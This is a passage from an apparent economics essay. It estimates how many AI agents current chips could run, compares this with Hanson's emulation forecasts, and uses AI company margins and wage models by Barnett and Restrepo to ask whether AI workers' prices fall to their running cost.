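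Karnofsky treats this as a starting point, since the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to run on less of it. This reasoning is very close to Shulman's *h* × *e* argument of 2008. Karnofsky thanks Shulman and borrows his description of a world with few AIs and many available computers, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". The argument also has the same problem as Miller's rented hardware. A developer who rented the machines and spent the whole budget on training would have a model and nothing to run it on, though investors would presumably pay for more machine time once the model worked.

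Both inputs come from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, usually called *Bio Anchors*. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains that Cotra estimated how much computation a human brain does, then how much training a neural network of that size would take, then adjusted for better algorithms. For the brain, she drew on Carlsmith's analysis, which grew out of arguments Amodei made while advising Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is about a tenth of Cotra's central figure for running the model. His 10³⁰ FLOP is about ten times what she expected to be available in 2036, and is near the 30th percentile of her estimates for a model that can learn from quick feedback. He notes that her central assumptions would give even more copies.

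### What has happened to those figures

Nobody has come close to using 10³⁰ FLOP to train one model. GPT-3, the most advanced AI when Cotra wrote her report, took about 10²³ FLOP, according to Astral Codex Ten's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026). The 40 million H100-equivalents in the world in late 2026, all running at top speed, would need about 290 days to perform 10³⁰ FLOP.

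Models became useful long before reaching that figure. Alexander finds that Cotra's premises held up impressively well but that her forecast was about twenty years too late. The main error was in her rate of algorithmic progress, meaning how quickly better methods reduce the computing needed for a given ability. Alexander adds that only one study of that rate existed at the time, its figure was far too low, and Cotra had rounded it down.

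Running a model has also turned out to take less computing than Karnofsky assumed, at least by one measure. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion operations to produce a token (a word or a piece of one). It puts human thought at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 8 tokens a second. At that pace GPT-5 needs 0.8 × 10¹² to 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s, 20 to 120 times less than Karnofsky's figure.

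This would suggest more copies than Karnofsky expected, except that the ratio of training to running computation has changed too. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token of data, and producing a token takes about two per parameter. The computation that trained a model can therefore produce about three times as many tokens as the model was trained on, whatever its size. For a model trained on 30 trillion tokens (an invented but realistic figure), that comes to 90 trillion tokens, or about 350,000 years of thinking at human pace.

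Karnofsky's figures give about 900 times as many years, because they imply a model that learns from the equivalent of 100 million years of experience. *Counting AGIs* quotes an estimate much closer to the rule of thumb, in which the chips that trained GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies in parallel, each producing 10 words a second. The rule leaves out the extra computing developers now use to train models by trial and error, and the fact that chips work less efficiently when they produce text than when they train.

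The overhang is smaller still for a company that already has customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in late 2025 and used 44 percent of them for inference. If it had stopped all training and experiments and used those chips to run copies, it could have run a little over twice as many. This doesn't refute Karnofsky, who was describing a far larger model that nobody has built. But a developer today gets most of its copies from machines it bought to serve customers, not from those freed when a training run ends.

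### OpenAI's workforce, counted by output

Epoch AI estimated how many human workers OpenAI's computers could match on tasks that models can already do. It first estimated how many tokens GPT-5 produces in a day. It assigned about 480,000 H100-equivalents to inference, which can do around 10²⁵ operations a day, enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens. As a check, it multiplied 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day by 4,000 tokens each, added a quarter for business customers, and got about 20 trillion. Its final estimate was 19 trillion tokens a day.

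A person thinking at 380 words a minute would produce about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour working day, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million people. But a token from GPT-5 may represent less work than a human one. In tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, OpenAI's output equals that of 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods gave a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90 percent range from 400,000 to about 300 million.

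The table applies several definitions of a worker to the same 480,000 H100-equivalents. Each eight-hour shift counts as one worker, so a mind that runs around the clock counts as three.

| What counts as one worker | Workers |
|---|---|
| An emulation that needs 20,000 H100-equivalents | 72 |
| A mind that needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's figure for the brain | 350,000 |
| A model that needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, Karnofsky's figure | 3.5 million |
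| GPT-5 doing METR's software tasks | 2.4 to 24 million |
| GPT-5 producing tokens at the pace of human thought | 80 million |

Epoch AI also makes the brain comparison, and says the result is about 500 times smaller than its own estimate. But its figures give a factor of about 60, or 20 after adjusting for shifts. That isn't a large disagreement for two such different methods, given that Epoch AI's own range spans a factor of 750.

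The change of unit matters more than the gap. Hanson counts copied people, whose number doesn't depend on the work they do, while Epoch AI defines a worker as an amount of output, so its count depends on the task. For example, GPT-5 translates with far fewer tokens than a person would need to think the translation through, so OpenAI's chips amount to more translators than programmers.

### Above human level at one task and below it at another

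A working emulation of a lawyer counts as one lawyer by construction, because it can read the file, calm the client down and notice that a clause looks odd, as she could. A trained model is not guaranteed to have the full range of a worker's abilities. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test of six models on real tasks from its own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of AI capabilities.

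This limits the count in a way that does not arise in the emulation estimates. If a model can do half the hours in a job and a person has to do the rest, each person can keep only one digital worker busy, however many chips there are. If the model can do 90 percent of the hours, each person can keep nine busy, and at 99 percent, each can keep 99 busy. The useful number of digital workers could therefore stay modest for years and then rise sharply as models learn the last few tasks, without any change in the hardware.

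The computing per worker is also much less stable for a model. Engineers can simplify an emulation only until it stops behaving like the person, whereas a model's developers choose its size and can replace the whole design. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of performance, measured on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. The choice of model makes an even bigger difference. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate how many agents, meaning continuously running sessions of a model, could run on the chips that can be built with the memory shipped from 2025 through 2027. They get 33 to 171 million with the most capable models and about 1.9 billion with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper open model.

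Even the hardware is hard to measure in the old unit, FLOP/s, which ignores memory and the links between chips. Li (2026) includes both in a new index in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's raw computing power grew 2.6-fold in one year, while its capacity to run agents, measured by the new index, grew 4.6-fold. At that rate, the number of agents the chips could run was doubling about every five and a half months, roughly twice as fast as the number of machine workers in Hanson's growth model.

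### How many agents fit on one emulation's hardware

In the 2026 count, one emulation needs 20,000 H100-equivalents, and one instance of a leading AI model is assumed to occupy 8 to 16 H100s. The hardware for one emulation could therefore run 1,250 to 2,500 instances of the model instead. This range is too low because one server handles many conversations at once.

To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, which takes most of the time. A single read can serve every conversation on the server. Suppose, using invented figures, that the read takes 20 milliseconds and each conversation adds 0.1 milliseconds of work. A server with one conversation produces about 50 tokens a second. With a hundred conversations, each gets 33 tokens a second and the server produces 3,300 in total. Users wait 50% longer for each token, but each token costs one sixty-seventh as much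 to produce.

Hanson's rule that running a mind twice as fast costs twice as much therefore does not hold for AI models. In this example, raising the speed from 33 to 50 tokens a second makes each conversation about a hundred times more expensive. Running the model more slowly greatly reduces the cost per conversation at first, until the server has no memory left for more conversations.

The AgentPerf benchmark measures how much sharing is possible in practice. According to NVIDIA, testers replay recorded sessions of coding agents, including their tool use, and count how many a system can run at once at a set speed. The speeds range from 20 to 180 tokens a second, according to Forkast. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the H200 (an H100 with more memory) ran 1.4 agents per chip and the newer GB300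 ran 57.5.

A GB300 has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so 20,000 H100-equivalents are about 8,000 GB300s. Together they have 2.3 petabytes of memory, just enough for the 2026 count's central case. The last row of the table, for the most capable models, uses the ratio between Li and Bye's totals. That ratio implies that the same chips can run between 1/58 and 1/11 as many agents with such a model as with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

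| Hardware that could run one emulation | Model | Agents at once |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 H100s, without sharing (the 2026 claim) | A leading model | 1,250 to 2,500 |
| 20,000 H200s | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28,000 |
| 8,000 GB300s | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 460,000 |
| 8,000 GB300s | The most capable models | 8,000 to 41,000 |

The corrected figure for the most capable models is therefore 3 to 33 times the original one. Actual H100s would do worse than the H200s in the second row because they have less memory for conversations. Long sessions also take up more memory than short ones, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* predicts that a computing shortage will affect long sessions in particular.

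Sharing also reduces the power needed per agent. At 20 tokens a second, GB300s run 91,507 agents per megawatt, so each agent draws about 11 watts, roughly half as much as a human brain. The most capable models would need roughly 120 to 630 watts per agent, compared with 20 megawatts for an emulation on H100s.

Speed is harder to compare, because a model that thinks faster than a programmer can still take longer to finish the same work. AgentPerf's fastest setting, 180 tokens a second, is about 22 times the pace of human thought. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that one company will run a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, using 6 percent of its computing. But if a model runs at 180 tokens a second and needs as many tokens as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks, it would take between 9 minutes and an hour and a half to do an hour of human work.

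### Copies that don't learn on the job

Copies can share a server only because they stay identical. A model's parameters normally don't change while it works. Each conversation has its own short-term memory, which disappears when the session ends unless the software saves notes. An emulated brain's synapses change all day, so two copies of Maria who start the morning with identical brains have different ones by evening.

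If each copy of a model learned from its own work by changing its parameters, each copy would need its own set. A server could no longer use one set for a hundred conversations, and 8 to 16 H100s per instance would be about right. The 2026 claim is therefore a fair estimate for models that learn this way, which companies don't usually run. Engineers might avoid keeping a full set for each copy by storing only its changes, but the more a copy learned, the more it would cost to run.

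In Hanson's terms, a session is a spur, and anything learned about the client during the session is lost when it ends. Companies that use models today have a workforce made up entirely of spurs, with written notes in place of experience.

Copies of an AI model can pool what they learn more easily than copies of an emulation could. A developer can collect the records of millions of sessions, train the next version on them and replace every copy overnight, whereas nobody knows how to merge what two copies of Maria learned in separate offices back into one brain. Epoch AI points out that digital workers who shared what they learned in this way could accumulate knowledge much faster than people do. They would still have to divide up the work, however, and Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that even millions of automated researchers might be held back by how well anyone can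 split a problem, coordinate the parts and combine the results.

### What Hanson makes of language models

In Overcoming Bias' *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, written before the current models, Hanson argued that cheap emulations would take back many of the mental tasks that humans had recently lost to computers. His reason was that the brain's software is highly integrated and abstract, while programmers build theirs out of modules, which makes it smaller and quicker to write but also makes it rot sooner. He thought that, for a long time, making artificial software as good as a brain would take unrealistically large investments.

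Language models don't fit this picture very well. In one respect they are more like brains than ordinary programs, because training shapes the whole network together instead of people assembling it from modules. The large investments have also arrived. Li and Bye estimate that AI companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on chips and data centers.

Hanson doesn't seem to have changed his forecast much in response. In a 2023 post, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he still expected the next great speedup in growth sometime in the next few centuries. On the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, he compared emulations with language models and likened the human brain to an old software system. The interview also covered a pause in innovation lasting several centuries and the prospect of full human-level AI in the next 60 to 90 years. He argued that chess and routine benchmarks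 poorly predict how AI will perform in the economy, and that AI is hard to maintain in the long run.

He has a good case on benchmarks, because the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index failed its employee test. The argument about maintenance seems weaker for models, since developers regularly train a new one instead of patching the old one for decades. A horizon of 60 to 90 years also looks much too long when the cost of a given level of performance falls 13-fold in a year, though the interview took place before today's agents existed.

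Even if Hanson is right about the timing, emulations would arrive in a market where AI models already do much of the work. To take over any of that work on 2026 hardware, one emulated lawyer would have to be worth more than all the agents that could run on the same chips, which number at least 8,000.

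## Whether AI workers multiply until they earn only their running cost

Hanson claims that investors and the emulations themselves keep adding copies until one more copy earns only what it costs to run. A trained model collects no wage, so for models the claim has to be about prices. Customers pay the model's owner, usually by the token, and the owner pays for the computing. If competition pushes the price down to the cost of computing, the number of AI workers will grow until another one would be worth less to customers than it costs to run. If the price stays higher, owners will run fewer of them.

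### More workers than the factories can use

The closest modern relative of Hanson's argument is an essay for Epoch AI by Barnett (2025), *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Barnett defines as technology that can replace human workers in every task, including physical ones. He starts from a standard equation much like the one in Hanson's growth model, without the separate term for ordinary computers:

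*Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ*

As before, *A* is technology, *L* is human and artificial labor, *K* is other capital, and the wage is what one more worker would add to output:

*wage = a × A × Lᵃ⁻¹ × Kᵇ*

Because *a* is less than one, the wage falls as labor grows, unless capital or technology grows enough to make up for it. In Hanson's model, investors build other capital as fast as output grows, but Barnett thinks they might not be able to build it that fast. He points out that the world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railroad network would take enormous planning and slow permitting.

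With the exponents from Hanson's growth model (0.25 for labor and 0.5 for other capital), a hundredfold increase in labor cuts the wage by 97 percent if capital stays fixed. If capital also grows a hundredfold, the wage still falls by 68 percent, because the exponents add up to less than one. Barnett attributes such a sum to land and other inputs whose supply is fixed. Technology would have to become about three times as productive to offset the 68 percent fall.

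AGIs would also lower the Malthusian floor under wages. Barnett takes their subsistence level to be the energy they need, which might be far less than a person needs. He rejects the common reply that humans will always have a comparative advantage in something. The theory shows that both sides gain from trade, but it sets no minimum on what humans earn.

Barnett guesses that the chance of human wages falling below subsistence is one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. His near-term estimate is no higher because AGI would also speed up construction and invention, which he thinks could keep wages up for many years. In the long run, he expects invention to run into physical limits. Productivity that grew by 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would rise by a factor of about 10¹²⁹, which is hard to believe. The argument for limits seems right, though it gives little idea of when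 they would start to matter.

His forecast is also weaker than Hanson's claim, because wages can fall below what a person needs to live on without falling to an AI worker's running cost. If a person needs $5 an hour to live and an AI worker costs 10 cents an hour to run, a wage of $1 an hour is too low for the person but still ten times the AI worker's running cost.

### Wages tied to the price of computing

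Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, reaches a different result from a model with no separate factories or roads. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, assumes that people or computers can do any piece of work:

*work done = human labor + computing used ÷ computing needed per unit of work*

Once AI can do everything and computing is plentiful, a worker whose job AI also does earns:

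*wage = value of a unit of computing × computing needed to replicate the worker's skill*

Hiring a person frees up computers for other work, so an employer will pay at most what those computers cost to rent. Suppose an H100 chip, at the March 2026 rent of $2.35 an hour, takes ten hours to do what a bookkeeper does in one. Nobody will then pay the bookkeeper more than $23.50 an hour. If better software cuts the chip's time to one hour, the most she can charge is $2.35 an hour.

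Restrepo's result assumes that every job can be replicated with a finite amount of computing, that the supply of computing grows without limit, and that markets are competitive. He expects the first condition to hold even for therapists, since an AI system that knew its patient perfectly and never got tired might make up for the missing human touch. If replacing therapists took a great deal of computing, their wages could stay high.

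He separates bottleneck work, which an economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can grow without. Producing energy and maintaining infrastructure are bottlenecks, while hospitality, crafts and customer support may be supplementary. In his model, AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, alone or alongside people, but some supplementary work may stay entirely human. Staying human doesn't make that work well paid, because firms would automate it if its wage rose above the cost of the computing that could replace it.

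Restrepo argues that human wages as a whole still end up at least as high as before AGI, because a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. The wider economy must therefore pay them at least that much to stay. Restrepo assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources, and grants that the argument fails if production needs anything else in limited supply, because the people in the zone would have to outbid the AI economy for it. Barnett's pessimism depends on such resources, mainly land and energy. Since data centers already compete with other users for grid connections, Barnett's assumption looks closer to the truth for now. Restrepo answers that AGI would also help expand the supply of energy and land, and that people own the land.

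An AI worker in Restrepo's model earns the market price of the computing it uses, which can differ from Hanson's running cost. That price depends on what computing can produce, and Restrepo takes the growth of computing as given. The price could therefore stay far above the cost of making and powering a chip, and chip owners would collect the difference. Competition would remove that difference only if chipmakers could expand freely.

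His own figures suggest that the full effect is years away. He puts a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, so matching four billion workers would take 1,000 to 100,000 times the computing power of the world's stock of AI chips in late 2026. If the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will reach that level in 7 to 12 years. The effect could come sooner, because today's models do some jobs with far less computing than a brain.

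How workers fare during the transition depends on what limits automation. If computing is scarce, firms first automate the tasks that are cheapest to automate, workers move to the remaining ones, and wages change gradually. If software is the obstacle, a worker may earn a high premium for the last task that AI can't do, then lose that premium all at once when somebody works out how to automate the task.

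### Copies that can't refuse

Hanson's 1994 essay discusses at length who would agree to be copied, and at what wage. Neither question matters for a trained model, because it needs no minimum income and nobody asks for its consent. Its owner can start another million copies whenever they would earn more than they cost.

The same owner can also hold the number down. A family of emulated lawyers that wanted to keep its wages up would have to stop its own members from undercutting it. An AI company simply sets a price, and its copies can't go into business for themselves unless someone steals the model. If the company has enough computing and wants the largest profit, the price it picks depends on how readily customers leave when it charges more:

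*share of the price that is profit over running cost = 1 ÷ e*

Here *e* is the elasticity of demand for that company's own model. If a 1 percent price increase cuts the model's sales by 2 percent, *e* is 2 and the most profitable price is twice the running cost. If the same increase cuts sales by 10 percent, the most profitable price is only about 11 percent above running cost. Good rivals raise *e*, which pushes the price toward running cost even when only one company owns each model.

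### What AI workers earn above their running cost

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, which for an AI company is mostly the cost of running its models. Anthropic had to disclose its accounts before listing its shares in November 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company took in $16.28 billion in the first half of the year and spent $2.4 billion on serving the tokens it sold. That is a gross margin of 85 percent, the same figure Palazzolo uses in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*.

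*OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) gives OpenAI's totals for 2024 and 2025 from audited accounts. *Cash Burn and Revenue Both Triple* (Long Yue, 2026) covers OpenAI's first quarter of 2026.

| Company and period | Revenue | Cost of serving customers | Gross margin | Revenue as a multiple of that cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $3.7 billion | $2.65 billion | 28% | 1.4 |
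| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07 billion | $7.5 billion | 43% | 1.7 |
| OpenAI, first quarter of 2026 | $5.7 billion | $3.5 billion | 39% | 1.6 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.28 billion | $2.4 billion | 85% | 6.8 |

Hanson expected almost all emulations to earn between one and four times their running cost. OpenAI's models are inside that range and Anthropic's are well outside it.

The two companies' margins aren't fully comparable. Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share on some channels, as JRJ's *OpenAI's Quarterly Revenue Reaches $10 Billion for the First Time* (2026) explains. OpenAI also spends money serving more than a billion weekly users, of whom a little over 100 million pay.

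These differences can't explain why Anthropic's margin rose. Its revenue grew about 14-fold in a year, while the cost of serving customers rose only 135 percent. By those figures, its margin a year earlier was about 12 percent. The gap between the revenue from Anthropic's models and the cost of running them therefore became much wider in the year when AI agents began to do a lot of paid work.

Published prices give a rough idea of the hourly "wage". Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment research firm, lists what the company charges per million output tokens. If an hour's worth of human work takes Anthropic's models 100,000 to 1 million tokens, as it took GPT-5 in METR's tests, and every model has the company's average margin, that work costs:

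| Model | Price per million output tokens | Price for an hour's worth of work | Running cost at an 85 percent margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | $10 | $1 to $10 | 15 cents to $1.50 |
| Opus 5.5 | $20 | $2 to $20 | 30 cents to $3 |
| Fable 5.1 | $50 | $5 to $50 | 75 cents to $7.50 |

These figures exclude what customers pay for the text a model reads, which can be a large part of an agent's bill. Still, an agent's work already costs much less than a programmer's, even with the markup.

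If Anthropic's prices fell to running cost, demand would grow about 6.8-fold under the inverse-proportion rule and 46-fold under the square-root rule. If demand responded to price as it does on average in real labor markets, it would not quite triple. The markup therefore matters for the number of AI workers, though even a 46-fold increase is small compared with the range of the emulation estimates.

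### Paying for the next model

AI companies spread the cost of training a model over many copies, as Hanson expected for emulations. But they have to keep paying to train new models, because they can no longer charge a premium for a model once a rival releases a better one.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of the year. Of this, $2.4 billion went to serving customers, and the other $6.5 billion or so presumably went mostly to training and research. To cover both, Anthropic's models had to earn 3.7 times their running cost. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development, including salaries, in 2025, so its models would have needed to earn about 3.6 times their running cost. They earned 1.7 times that cost, and the company made a large loss.

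A price equal to running cost therefore doesn't cover the cost of developing the next model. As long as companies keep competing to build better models, either customers pay a markup or investors cover the difference. If models stopped improving, companies could stop spending on development, rivals would soon catch up, and competition would eliminate the markup.

Lower prices and higher computing costs reduced Anthropic's margin in the third quarter of 2026, much as Shulman expected for emulations. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan 2026) reports that price reductions and contract discounts lowered the company's revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. Anthropic also spent $5 billion on short-term computing, which costs significantly more than computing under its long contracts. Its adjusted operating margin fell from 19 to 15 percent.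 Revenue still grew by 47 percent, and Anthropic expects its own data centers to replace the expensive computing, so one quarter is weak evidence of a trend.

### Price cuts and downloadable models

In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80 percent and its GPT-5.6 Terra model by 20 percent. Zhang Beibei (2026), in *OpenAI's Rapid Growth Hits the Brakes*, attributes the cuts partly to the progress of open models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek, and partly to customers becoming more careful about spending on AI.

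After an 80 percent price cut, a model's revenue stays the same only if customers use it five times as much. By mid-August, Luna was the third most used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, while Claude Opus 5 was ninth. Sacra notes that these rankings count tokens, not money. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) credits "aggressive price cuts" with part of OpenAI's recovery, along with better models and agents. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the growth came from price alone.

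Customers can switch AI providers easily. Kahn reports that many of Anthropic's contracts let customers use less or leave with little or no notice, and Sacra describes companies moving work back and forth between Anthropic and OpenAI as new models come out. Customers also switch for reasons other than price. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched its own legal product.

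Downloadable models put a different kind of pressure on prices because any company with enough chips can run a model like Kimi K3. Several hosts can then sell exactly the same worker, and a host that didn't train the model has no training costs to recover. Hanson's argument should apply to such a model almost unchanged, with prices close to running cost. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that the lowest prices are already below the cost of serving, and that private lenders cover the losses. Unlike an emulation, which would have to stop if it earned less than its running cost, a model can keep running at a loss for as long as someone is willing to fund it, though such a price isn't a stable end point.

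Open and closed models differ in price partly because they need different amounts of computing. Li and Bye estimate that the same chips can run 11 to 58 times as many agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro as with the most capable models. A customer who pays ten times more for a closed model may therefore be paying no markup. Anthropic's own prices vary fivefold between Sonnet and Fable.

The 13-fold annual fall in the price of a given level of performance doesn't settle the question either, because running costs have been falling too. Better evidence for convergence would be shrinking margins on models about a year old, once several rivals and a downloadable model could do the same work. Persistently wide margins on those older models would count against convergence, as would a leading company staying so far ahead for several years that customers had no real alternative. No AI company publishes margins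 for each model. The evidence so far fits a market in which older abilities become cheap quickly and the newest ones carry a large markup, but the claim about older abilities is partly a guess.

### Where demand for AI labor could run short

Even at running cost, an AI worker is worth having only if there is work for it to do. Suppose an AI system drafts a contract for $2 and a lawyer who earns $70 an hour spends half an hour checking it. The contract costs $37, and $35 of that goes to the lawyer. If the AI becomes ten times cheaper, the contract still costs $35.20. Under the inverse-proportion rule, clients then want about 5 percent more contracts, so demand for AI drafting also rises by about 5 percent. If no lawyer had to check the contracts, clients would want ten times as much AI drafting.

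Scarce equipment has the same effect. If a laboratory's one microscope is busy day and night, cheaper AI researchers can choose better experiments but can't run more of them. The same goes for building work that has to wait for a permit.

Barnett expects people to hesitate before trusting AGI with management and government, and he thinks regulation and a preference for human workers could also protect some jobs. He treats these as reasons for human wages to stay up for a while, but they are also reasons for the number of AI workers to grow more slowly than their low cost would suggest.

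Some demand may run out, since people want only so many contracts however cheap they are. Restrepo's supplementary work is a milder version of this idea, because the economy can keep growing without any more of it. He expects the owners of computers to move them to work that does limit growth, such as mastering fusion energy. The total number of AI workers can therefore keep growing even if demand runs out in one trade after another, as long as the bottleneck work can use them.

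### How robots and cheaper capital would change the limits

These limits can loosen. If clients in the contract example trust the AI enough that the lawyer needs only three minutes, the contract costs $5.50. A tenfold fall in the price of AI then raises demand by about half instead of 5 percent. Robots could do physical work and help build the factories and power lines that other workers need. Restrepo includes robots in his model by treating computing as a bundle of computing and energy. djbinder's six-week payback time for a robot suggests that investors would buy a great many. Barnett calls the simple version of his own argument "imprecise and potentially misleading" because AGI would increase capital and technology along with labor.

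Faster growth in capital would let AI workers multiply further, but their wages would take longer to fall to their running cost. The table uses his equation with Hanson's exponents, for workers assumed to start at $50 an hour and cost 50 cents an hour to run.

| Other capital and technology | Growth in the workforce before the wage reaches 50 cents |
|---|---|
| Capital and technology stay the same | 460-fold |
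| Capital grows tenfold for every hundredfold growth in workers | 10,000-fold |
| Capital grows as fast as the workforce | 100 million-fold |
| Capital grows as fast, and technology becomes ten times as productive | 1 trillion-fold |

Low wages for AI workers are therefore a poor sign of how many there are. Their pay falls to running cost at a comparatively small population if bottlenecks are tight, while a far larger population could all earn well above running cost if bottlenecks are loose.

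With four billion human workers at the start, even the first row implies about 1.9 trillion workers. If each were an agent drawing 11 watts, like those running DeepSeek V4 Pro on the newest chips, they would use about 20 terawatts, roughly as much as humanity uses now, and the other rows would need far more. Without much more efficient hardware, energy would become expensive long before wages fell to 50 cents, and running costs would rise until they matched wages.
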